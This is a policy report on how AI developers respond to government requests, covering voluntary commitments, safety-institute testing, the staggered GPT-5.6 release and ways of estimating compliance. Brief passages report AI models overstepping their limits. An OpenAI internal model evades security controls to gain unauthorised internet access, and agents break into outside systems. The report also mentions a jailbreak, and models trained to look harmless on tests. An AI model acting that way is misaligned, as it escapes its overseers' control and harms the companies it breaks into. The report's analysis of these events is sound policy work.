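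| Pause or restrict a product | High, especially once the product is running | Court orders, fines or blocking, sometimes within days | Meta and DeepSeek agreed, while X held out until it faced formal action |

The burden of complying explains much of the pattern. Platforms remove rule-breaking posts whether the government asking has strong or weak powers to compel them. They also acted on about a third of the posts reported by American researchers, who had no such powers, though those posts much less clearly broke the rules. The power to compel removal can add little when the platform already wants the post gone.

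The requests to pause a product are different, because every regulator that obtained a pause could have used binding powers next, and X and DeepSeek had each refused a regulator at least once. This section has no example of a platform pausing a valuable product for a regulator that had no power to act on a refusal. That may be because platforms would refuse, or because regulators without such powers seldom ask.

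## What AI companies have done when asked

Governments have asked AI developers for promises, for early access to their models and, since June 2026, for limits on a release. Developers usually agree, but they have kept their promises unevenly. OpenAI was the first developer that American officials asked to limit a release in advance, and it held its new models back from most customers for 13 days. Unlike the data regulator that obtained pauses from Meta and X, the White House offices that made the request could not punish a refusal themselves, but another part of the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

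### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and label AI-generated media. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered the same issues.

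Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 items. A company earned a point for each item that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had done. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

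The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores on individual items varied even more.

| Item | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
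| Test for every kind of risk listed in the promise | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

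These scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, because the details could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

Other scores are too generous. The average for the promise to label AI-generated media was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. Without the four items for that promise, the overall average falls to about 46%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child abuse.

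The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 43%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. A researcher could test this by applying the same 30 items to archived web pages from June 2023, and to developers that did not make these promises, such as Mistral.

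### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would define the level at which the company considered risks intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. A company that could not do this would not develop or release the model. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

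Four more companies later joined the original 16. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated review by a non-profit that tests AI models. But a published framework can leave out part of what the company promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged in February 2025 that most of the original 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

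The promise probably affected when some companies published their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025, within about a week of the French summit. They might have published eventually without a deadline, but three companies are unlikely to have published so close together by chance. The promise cannot explain all twelve frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023.

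Keeping the promise to hold back a dangerous model could cost a company far more than publishing a document. The promise is also harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and judges its own models against it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise at the time but said governments would need to back it with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

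### The European code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act.

The code is a voluntary but recognised way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, which is binding. Meta did not sign, so it must show that it meets the same duties in some other way, which is less convenient and may bring closer questioning.

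Meta refused to sign the European code, although it had signed both the White House promises and the Seoul commitments. Those were short, and Meta could largely decide what they required. The code was much more detailed, and the Commission could use it to judge whether Meta was obeying the law. A company's willingness to sign a vague promise is therefore weak evidence that it will accept a specific one.

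### Access for testing

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the American institute, now CAISI, at the end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues scored the companies. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number to five. CAISI has also renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia do not appear in any of these announcements, although they could share models without a formal agreement.

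Digital Policy Alert reports that, under the newer agreements, developers may give testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its protections. This requires more trust than ordinary access because the developer is sharing a more dangerous version of its product.

Several developers, including Google, have also given the British institute, AISI, access to their models. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. There seems to be no public list of models that developers declined to share, so outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate.

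Some tests have led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after the institutes found a way around them.

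In these cases the testers changed what the companies did by telling them something they didn't know. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix a flaw that let strangers hijack its customers' accounts, so CAISI didn't need to threaten it. These cases are good evidence that giving testers access can be useful, but the companies chose which cases to describe, and they would be unlikely to blog about a weakness they left alone because it was expensive to fix.

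### The order of June 2026

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on early access to powerful models. Officials spent weeks arguing about how strict and how mandatory the scheme should be. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House abruptly postponed the order after inviting AI executives to a signing.

The main change in the final executive order was how long the government could have access to a model. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

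*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for developers to share those models with the government. The 30 days of government access would come before a developer gave the model to "other trusted partners", so officials might see it well over a month before the public did.

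The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but developers could still have reasons to take part. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster suggest in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that early contact could help a developer influence who the trusted partners are and build credibility with national security agencies. These benefits are part of R, the value of the regulator's goodwill in the earlier inequality.

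### Two models withdrawn and three held back

The scheme did not yet exist when officials began to intervene in releases.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| First half of June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends both for all customers |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that the government wants a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
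| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies; the government lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations |
| A few days later | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a wide release of GPT-5.6 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases it widely |

The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic was binding. It used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the directive but obeyed it. The company withdrew the models from Americans as well, perhaps because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The suspension lasted about two weeks, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

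Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 73.5% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 74.2% for an earlier preview of Mythos, which may explain the officials' view.

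OpenAI still rated the model below the "critical" level for cyber attacks in its safety framework, because the model found parts of an attack on two web browsers but never assembled a working attack. Officials therefore asked for more caution than the framework required. The limit also covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheapest.

OpenAI agreed but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It called compliance the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

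CAISI then tested the model further. A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). None of these accounts credits CAISI with persuading OpenAI to wait.

### How much the request changed

The request delayed the wide release by at most 13 days, and possibly less, because OpenAI already knew it might need to release the model in stages. It also planned two more weeks of testing by people before the wide release, though it may have added this testing only because it had to wait.

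The request more clearly affected who could use the model. OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer or to keep the number near 20. Without the request, it would very probably have given more companies access on 26 June.

Nobody has shown that the delay made anyone safer. Public accounts don't show whether CAISI found a problem or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The delay would have been useful if it gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use GPT-5.6 to find them, but about 20 companies could fix only a limited number of flaws in 13 days.

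OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are easier to work out. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, beginning before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it already valued a good relationship with the officials. By late June it had also seen an order lead Anthropic to suspend its models. That suspension lasted about two weeks, roughly as long as OpenAI's own delay, but it was still in force, with no public end date, when OpenAI had to decide. A similar order could have left OpenAI with no customers at all for the new model. Waiting also put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than usual, because its closest competitor's best models were off the market too.

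### Voluntary request or informal licence

The White House denied that it had approved the release. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official also called the tests and meetings voluntary.

Critics think the government is licensing models without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the United States had operated an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described a "backdoor licensing regime" that repurposes existing legal powers. His description fits the directive to Anthropic better than the request to OpenAI, because officials used no legal power in making the request.

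The official was right about the law. No statute required OpenAI to wait, and the June order ruled out a mandatory licence. But the official also had a reason to deny giving permission, because admitting it would have been hard to reconcile with the order.

Accounts of what happened in private are closer to the critics' view. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive to Anthropic, spoke to Altman that same day. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI later described the arrangement more mildly, saying that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

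There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. Lutnick may not have needed to, since his department had restricted Anthropic's models earlier that month. The request was non-binding, so OpenAI could legally refuse it, but the department could plausibly have responded by restricting OpenAI's models too. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a developer would respond to a body without the backing of such a department.

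The arrangement gave OpenAI less protection than a formal licence would have. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. OpenAI had none of these and had to rely on officials to finish quickly, which they did. The FDIC, by contrast, asked banks to hold off on crypto and then left some of them waiting for many months.

### The unpublished August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary scheme, but an official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed it with officials the next day. There was still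 no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers objected to the secrecy. They have a practical reason to object, since a developer can hardly prepare for a request it has not seen. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the document and to develop the framework in the open (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

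Some secrecy is reasonable. If the test of how well models can attack computers were published, attackers would learn what to practise, and developers could train their models to look harmless on it. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish the review procedure, including how long it takes and what happens if a developer and the officials disagree.

Outsiders cannot measure compliance without the procedure. If a developer releases a model next month, outsiders won't know whether the scheme covered it, whether the government asked for 30 days or whether the developer agreed. The government could publish these facts after each release without revealing anything about the tests.

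### The September accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September is public but only one page long. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The internal controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems, and an independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review progress. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 promises, did not sign the accord.

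The threat of legislation behind the accord was weak. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", but Duball reports that President Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress could not agree on any. The companies had other reasons to sign. OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems that summer, and a public promise was an easy way to reassure people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, both called the accord a start.

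It set no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Mostly from the company's own statement |
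| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Easily, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | Easily, because the announcement should be public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Mostly from the company's own statement |

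None of these deadlines has passed yet, so there is little conduct to judge. The companies had no common timetable for more than two months after signing, and agreed on one only when officials brought them back to discuss it. American banks also did little about the leveraged lending guidance until their supervisors followed it up. The banks then changed their lending, whereas the AI companies have so far only made their promises more specific.

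The new terms still leave the companies a lot of discretion. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December and comply fully without an audit ever taking place. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also write its own minimum standards. The most useful check in early 2027 will be whether the auditors get access to unreleased models and may publish what they find.

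### Delays that nobody asked for

AI developers also slow down by their own choice. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of building it, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models.

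OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got around the company's security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. No public account mentions a government request.

Politics may still have influenced these decisions. Calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, and a company that expects a law may want to show that it can restrain itself. That explanation fits Anthropic poorly, because Amodei asked Congress for legislation in the same essay. He may have hoped to make his case more convincing by accepting a delay first. Outsiders also have to trust both companies' accounts of the delays, since they cannot see when each company had planned to start training.

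Voluntary delays make it harder to judge the effect of a request. If an official had publicly asked Anthropic for a pause on 29 November, the announcement the next day would have looked like compliance, even though the company had already decided to wait.

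## How to estimate whether a developer will comply with an AI safety institute

AI safety institutes have made too few public requests for anyone to calculate how often developers comply. An official can still make a rough estimate by starting with how often firms comply with similar requests and adjusting for the differences. Every probability in this section is this report's own estimate, and others could reasonably reach different numbers.

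### The procedure

1. Name the exact act. People will argue about whether a developer "cooperated on safety", but they can agree on whether it gave testers a particular model by a particular date. Decide in advance whether a partial answer counts, such as five days of access instead of fourteen.
2. Choose the closest past cases by what the firm had to give up, whatever its industry. A request to hold back an AI product has more in common with the FDA's request to pause Elevidys than with a request to test an AI model.
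3. Start from the share of those cases in which the firm complied. If there are only a few, add one imaginary compliance and one imaginary refusal, so that *k* compliances in *n* cases give (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Statisticians call this Laplace's rule of succession. It turns two out of two into 75%, which is more believable than 100%.
4. Adjust for the differences. Compare the new request with the past cases on cost, backstop, the firm's dependence on the body that asks, ease of checking, and whether rivals get the same request. Score each +1 if it makes compliance likelier than in the past cases, −1 if it makes it less likely, and 0 if there is little difference. A very large difference can score 2. Add up the scores, then double the odds for each point above zero or halve them for each point below.
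5. State a range. Repeat the calculation with a factor of 1.5 and then 3 in place of 2, and then with any other defensible choice of past cases. Report the lowest and highest results.

Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. A total score of +1 doubles the odds to 6, which raises the probability of compliance to 6/(6 + 1), or 86%.

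The factor of 2 is a guess, because nobody has enough cases to estimate it. It is also easy to count the same thing twice. For example, the compliance rate among drug companies already partly reflects the FDA's power to revoke an approval, so an equally strong power behind a new request should score 0.

The result is the chance that a developer complies, which may be much larger than the chance that the request changes what it does.

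### Four requests

Suppose CAISI, acting on its own, makes each of these requests to a leading American developer.

| | Early access for testing | Fix for a specific flaw | Two-week limited release | Open-ended halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 75% | 60% | 57% | 40% |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Backstop | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dependence on CAISI | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ease of checking | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
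| Rivals get the request too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | +1 | +1 | −1 | −5 |
| Report's estimate | 86% | 75% | 40% | 2% |
| Range | 75–90% | 60–85% | 30–55% | Under 1% to 8% |

**Early access.** CAISI asks for two weeks with a developer's next flagship model before release. Five large American developers have signed testing agreements. In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta had not signed, though Meta said it expected to soon. With Laplace's rule, five signers out of six developers gives a starting rate of 6/8, or 75%. Counting Amazon and Nvidia as refusals would lower the starting rate to 60% and the final estimate to 75%.

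The backstop scores +1 because all five companies first agreed to testing before the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June. They already had some reason to worry. In May, people at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and Axios reported that the labs wanted to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

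Signing an agreement is easier than handing over a particular model on a particular day. NIST says only that developers "frequently" share versions with weaker safeguards, so some may have refused. The length of access also matters. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the June order's cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "victory" for the industry. A request for 90 days would score −1 on cost, which returns the estimate to 75%. The estimate for a two-week request from AISI is also about 75%, because AISI cannot invoke American export controls.

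If CAISI reports a way around a model's safeguards and asks the developer to close it within 30 days, the closest precedents are the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025. Each company counts as one case of compliance, to which we add one imaginary compliance. Both companies chose what to publicise, so it is prudent to add two imaginary refusals rather than one, which gives 3/5, or 60%. The backstop has become stronger since then, which raises the estimate to 75%.

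The range is wide because the cost of a fix depends on the flaw. If engineers can fix the flaw in an afternoon, the cost score is +1 and the estimate rises to 86%. If the fix would make the model refuse many legitimate requests, the cost score is −1 and the estimate falls to 60%.

A developer may also deny that the flaw matters. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government's June restrictions on Fable 5 followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The company still built a system to detect and block such attempts, and the government lifted the restrictions 18 days after imposing them. But Anthropic was acting under an order, and because it thought the problem was minor, it might have moved more slowly after a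 request.

If CAISI asks a developer to limit a new model to about 20 customers for 14 days, the estimated chance that it complies is 4/7, or 57%. This applies Laplace's rule of succession to five firms that received broadly similar requests. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek agreed, while Sarepta and X refused until regulators took formal action. OpenAI's compliance was a real concession. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman wrote on launch day that the company had been planning an "open access launch".

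A fixed two-week limit is less of a burden than most of those pauses were. But the other regulators had binding powers or could draw on another department's, and the firms expected to need their goodwill. CAISI acting alone has less to offer or threaten, so the estimate falls to 40%. If the commerce secretary joined the request, backstop and dependence would both score 0 and the estimate would rise to 73%. AISI has no American department behind it, so its backstop score is −2 and the estimate is 25%.

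Developers may suspect that CAISI acts with White House backing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. This raises concerns about independence, but it probably also makes the centre's non-binding requests harder to refuse.

Suppose CAISI asks one developer to stop training its next frontier model and gives no end date. No institute is publicly known to have made such a request. The closest comparison is the FDA's requests to withdraw a drug permanently. Endo complied, Oncopeptides agreed and then changed its mind, and Amgen refused. Counting only Endo as compliance gives an estimate of 2/5, or 40%.

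Everything else about the request makes compliance less likely. Amgen would have lost one product out of many, but a developer that stops training may lose its place in the industry. The FDA can see whether a drug is on sale, while CAISI has no routine way to see what a company's computers are doing. Scientific American notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind these models makes any slowdown harder to monitor. A score of −5 halves the odds five times, from 0.67 to 0.02.

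Developers have paused training for short periods without being asked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies chose what to stop and when to start again. An institute that asked for a two-week pause just after such an incident would probably get it, but the developer might have paused anyway.

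### When every developer has to agree

Some requests are useful even if only one developer agrees. For example, testers who get access to one developer's model still learn about that model. A halt to training is less useful if one developer carries on, because that developer can take the lead. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

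If five developers decide independently and each complies with probability *p*, the chance that all five comply is *p*⁵. This is 59% when *p* is 0.9 and 33% when *p* is 0.8. For a 90% chance that all five comply, *p* would have to be about 0.98. If a sixth developer with a 20% chance of complying joins five with a 90% chance each, the chance that all comply falls from 59% to 12%.

These developers do not decide independently, because they watch each other and deal with the same government. The chance that all five comply could therefore be higher or lower than *p*⁵.

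| Chance that each complies | All five comply, if refusals never coincide | If they decide independently | If they all decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 33% | 80% |

If five developers each have a 10% chance of refusing, and refusals never coincide, the chance that one of them refuses is 50%. Refusals might rarely coincide if a developer gains most by refusing when its rivals comply. For example, during a two-week limited release, the only company with a new model on general sale could win customers from the other four.

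If all five developers react to the same thing, their answers will tend to match. Every developer saw what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic, and all would notice if the government stopped caring about AI risks. The six companies that signed the September accord also accepted the same deadlines in December. According to Duball, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that developers were "moving together as one". But signing the accord required little of them, so it is weak evidence that they would move together if a request were burdensome.

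People often describe a halt to training as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to developers that fear losing to each other or to China. If this description is right, a developer will not comply unless it faces a penalty for continuing, even if it learns that its rivals will comply.

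Some developers may instead be willing to stop if they are confident that the others will. For them, a reliable way to check on each other could be enough. Some evidence for this comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers asked the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan. However, supporting a mechanism for a future slowdown is much easier than agreeing to stop now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

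### How far the comparison holds

CAISI and AISI issue no licences and lack a bank supervisor's daily contact with firms. They are more like EIOPA than the ECB in the dividend cases, so anyone who started from the ECB's results would need to lower their estimate of compliance a good deal.

The small number of leading developers makes compliance more likely, because an institute can speak to each of them and will notice a refusal quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, a government could run safety assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. It also calls the backstop the hardest part of such a scheme to specify.

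Developers have their own legal reasons to want testing. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over one of its models' break-ins, and Anthropic has warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. The law firm Ropes & Gray says voluntary schemes tend to become standards of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a company. A developer that skipped a test its rivals had taken might find that hard to explain after an accident. The firm also warns that early access puts a developer's trade secrets at risk, so the developer's lawyers will not all give the same advice.

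The American government is a large customer too. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI signed its own defence contract soon afterwards. Other developers could conclude that refusing the government is expensive, but Anthropic refused knowing it might lose the work.

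Export controls are the strongest reason to raise the estimate of compliance with CAISI. In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its two models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), which is faster than most bank or drug regulators act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation with broad implications for how companies develop and deploy AI.

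But cooperating did not protect Anthropic, so the threat is a weaker reason to cooperate. The Decoder, citing The Information, says that Anthropic had worked with the government on Fable's security before the release and that officials did not object to the plan. The order came three days after the release.

None of this helps much with developers outside the group. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot later limit the release or fix a flaw in copies others have downloaded. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, notes that anyone with the weights can remove the filters that block dangerous requests. An institute can test such a model without permission once it is public, but must make any request to delay or change it before release.

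Kahn adds that the most capable open models are Chinese and that their makers have little reason to please an American or British institute. They may respond to a regulator whose market they want, as DeepSeek did in South Korea. Developers in friendly countries may also hesitate, because the June order would have them submit models to an American intelligence agency. Some small American firms may not take part because they do not know what the scheme involves, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

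Requests to the leading developers can also push customers toward developers the institute doesn't ask. Kahn reports that many more American businesses began discussing open models after the June restrictions, because they no longer trusted that the best closed models would stay available. If these businesses switch, an institute could get full compliance from the companies it asks and still influence less of the market.

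### The argument over voluntary cooperation

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, defended the voluntary approach when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements, saying that working with industry helped the centre "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment". The agreements bring together experts from across government and allow the tests to change as models change. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the September accord's move towards self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

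The best argument for this view is that the people who know most about a new model work for the company that built it, and they may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine their employer. A compulsory scheme could replace some of those conversations with letters between lawyers. The record of early access and fixed flaws supports this argument, but it comes from CAISI and the companies themselves.

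Others think voluntary cooperation will fail when it matters most. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks. California Insider reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to make the government's review mandatory because big technology companies "will still try to cut corners". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the companies' training pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

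The low estimated chance that a developer would halt training on request is not evidence that higher costs reduce compliance, because the estimate assumes they do. The drug companies that resisted withdrawing drugs permanently are better evidence, though there are only a few. A law would not solve the whole problem, because an American statute would not bind a Chinese developer.

A third group argues that cooperation in the United States is already compulsory in practice. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the government's scheme "voluntary" in name only and sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that it was unclear at first whether the government had singled out Anthropic, and that the request to OpenAI showed that it had not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White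 House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, predicted that every model with comparable hacking abilities would need similar approval for the time being.

The GPT-5.6 case supports them, but Conner overstates his case when he says the government is punishing companies for not complying with requests to join the scheme. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused such a request before the June order. His argument also applies mainly to models that worry American security officials. The pressure he describes would not help AISI get access to a model, or help CAISI get a flaw fixed if no other department cares about it.

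If compliance is compulsory in practice, a developer that turns down a limited release will soon face an order or lose government business. If one refuses and nothing happens, other developers will learn that they can refuse too, and the 73% estimate for a request backed by the commerce secretary will be too high.

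## How to word a request, and what to do if it is refused

American officials may try to persuade a company to do almost anything, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce it into suppressing someone else's speech. Someone drafting a request needs to know how courts distinguish persuasion from coercion. A court may also treat a badly worded request as an order, which can create a procedural problem.

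### Where persuasion becomes coercion

In the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of publications that it considered harmful to the young. The commission could not prosecute anyone, but in its notices it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and told the distributor that the police had the lists too. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor had stopped circulating the publications for fear of ending up in court. The Supreme Court held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily and that the commission had violated the publishers' rights.

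In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance, and some of the policies broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London in February 2018 that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she published letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their relationships with the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA in May.

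To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Many courts consider four factors: the official's wording and tone, the official's authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. An offer to overlook a violation can be as coercive as a threat to pursue one, and polite wording doesn't rule out coercion. A lower court had found Vullo's letters even-handed, but the Supreme Court read them together with what she had allegedly said in private.

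The justices had to assume the NRA's account was true because the case had not reached trial. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

A month after *Vullo*, the court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (earlier called *Missouri v. Biden*). The plaintiffs lost six to three because they lacked standing, so the court did not decide whether government officials had broken the law. Standing requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, explains that most of the plaintiffs could not trace any particular removal to a particular government message. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often used their own judgement. The plaintiff with the strongest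 case could barely link past removals to officials, and could not show that more were likely.

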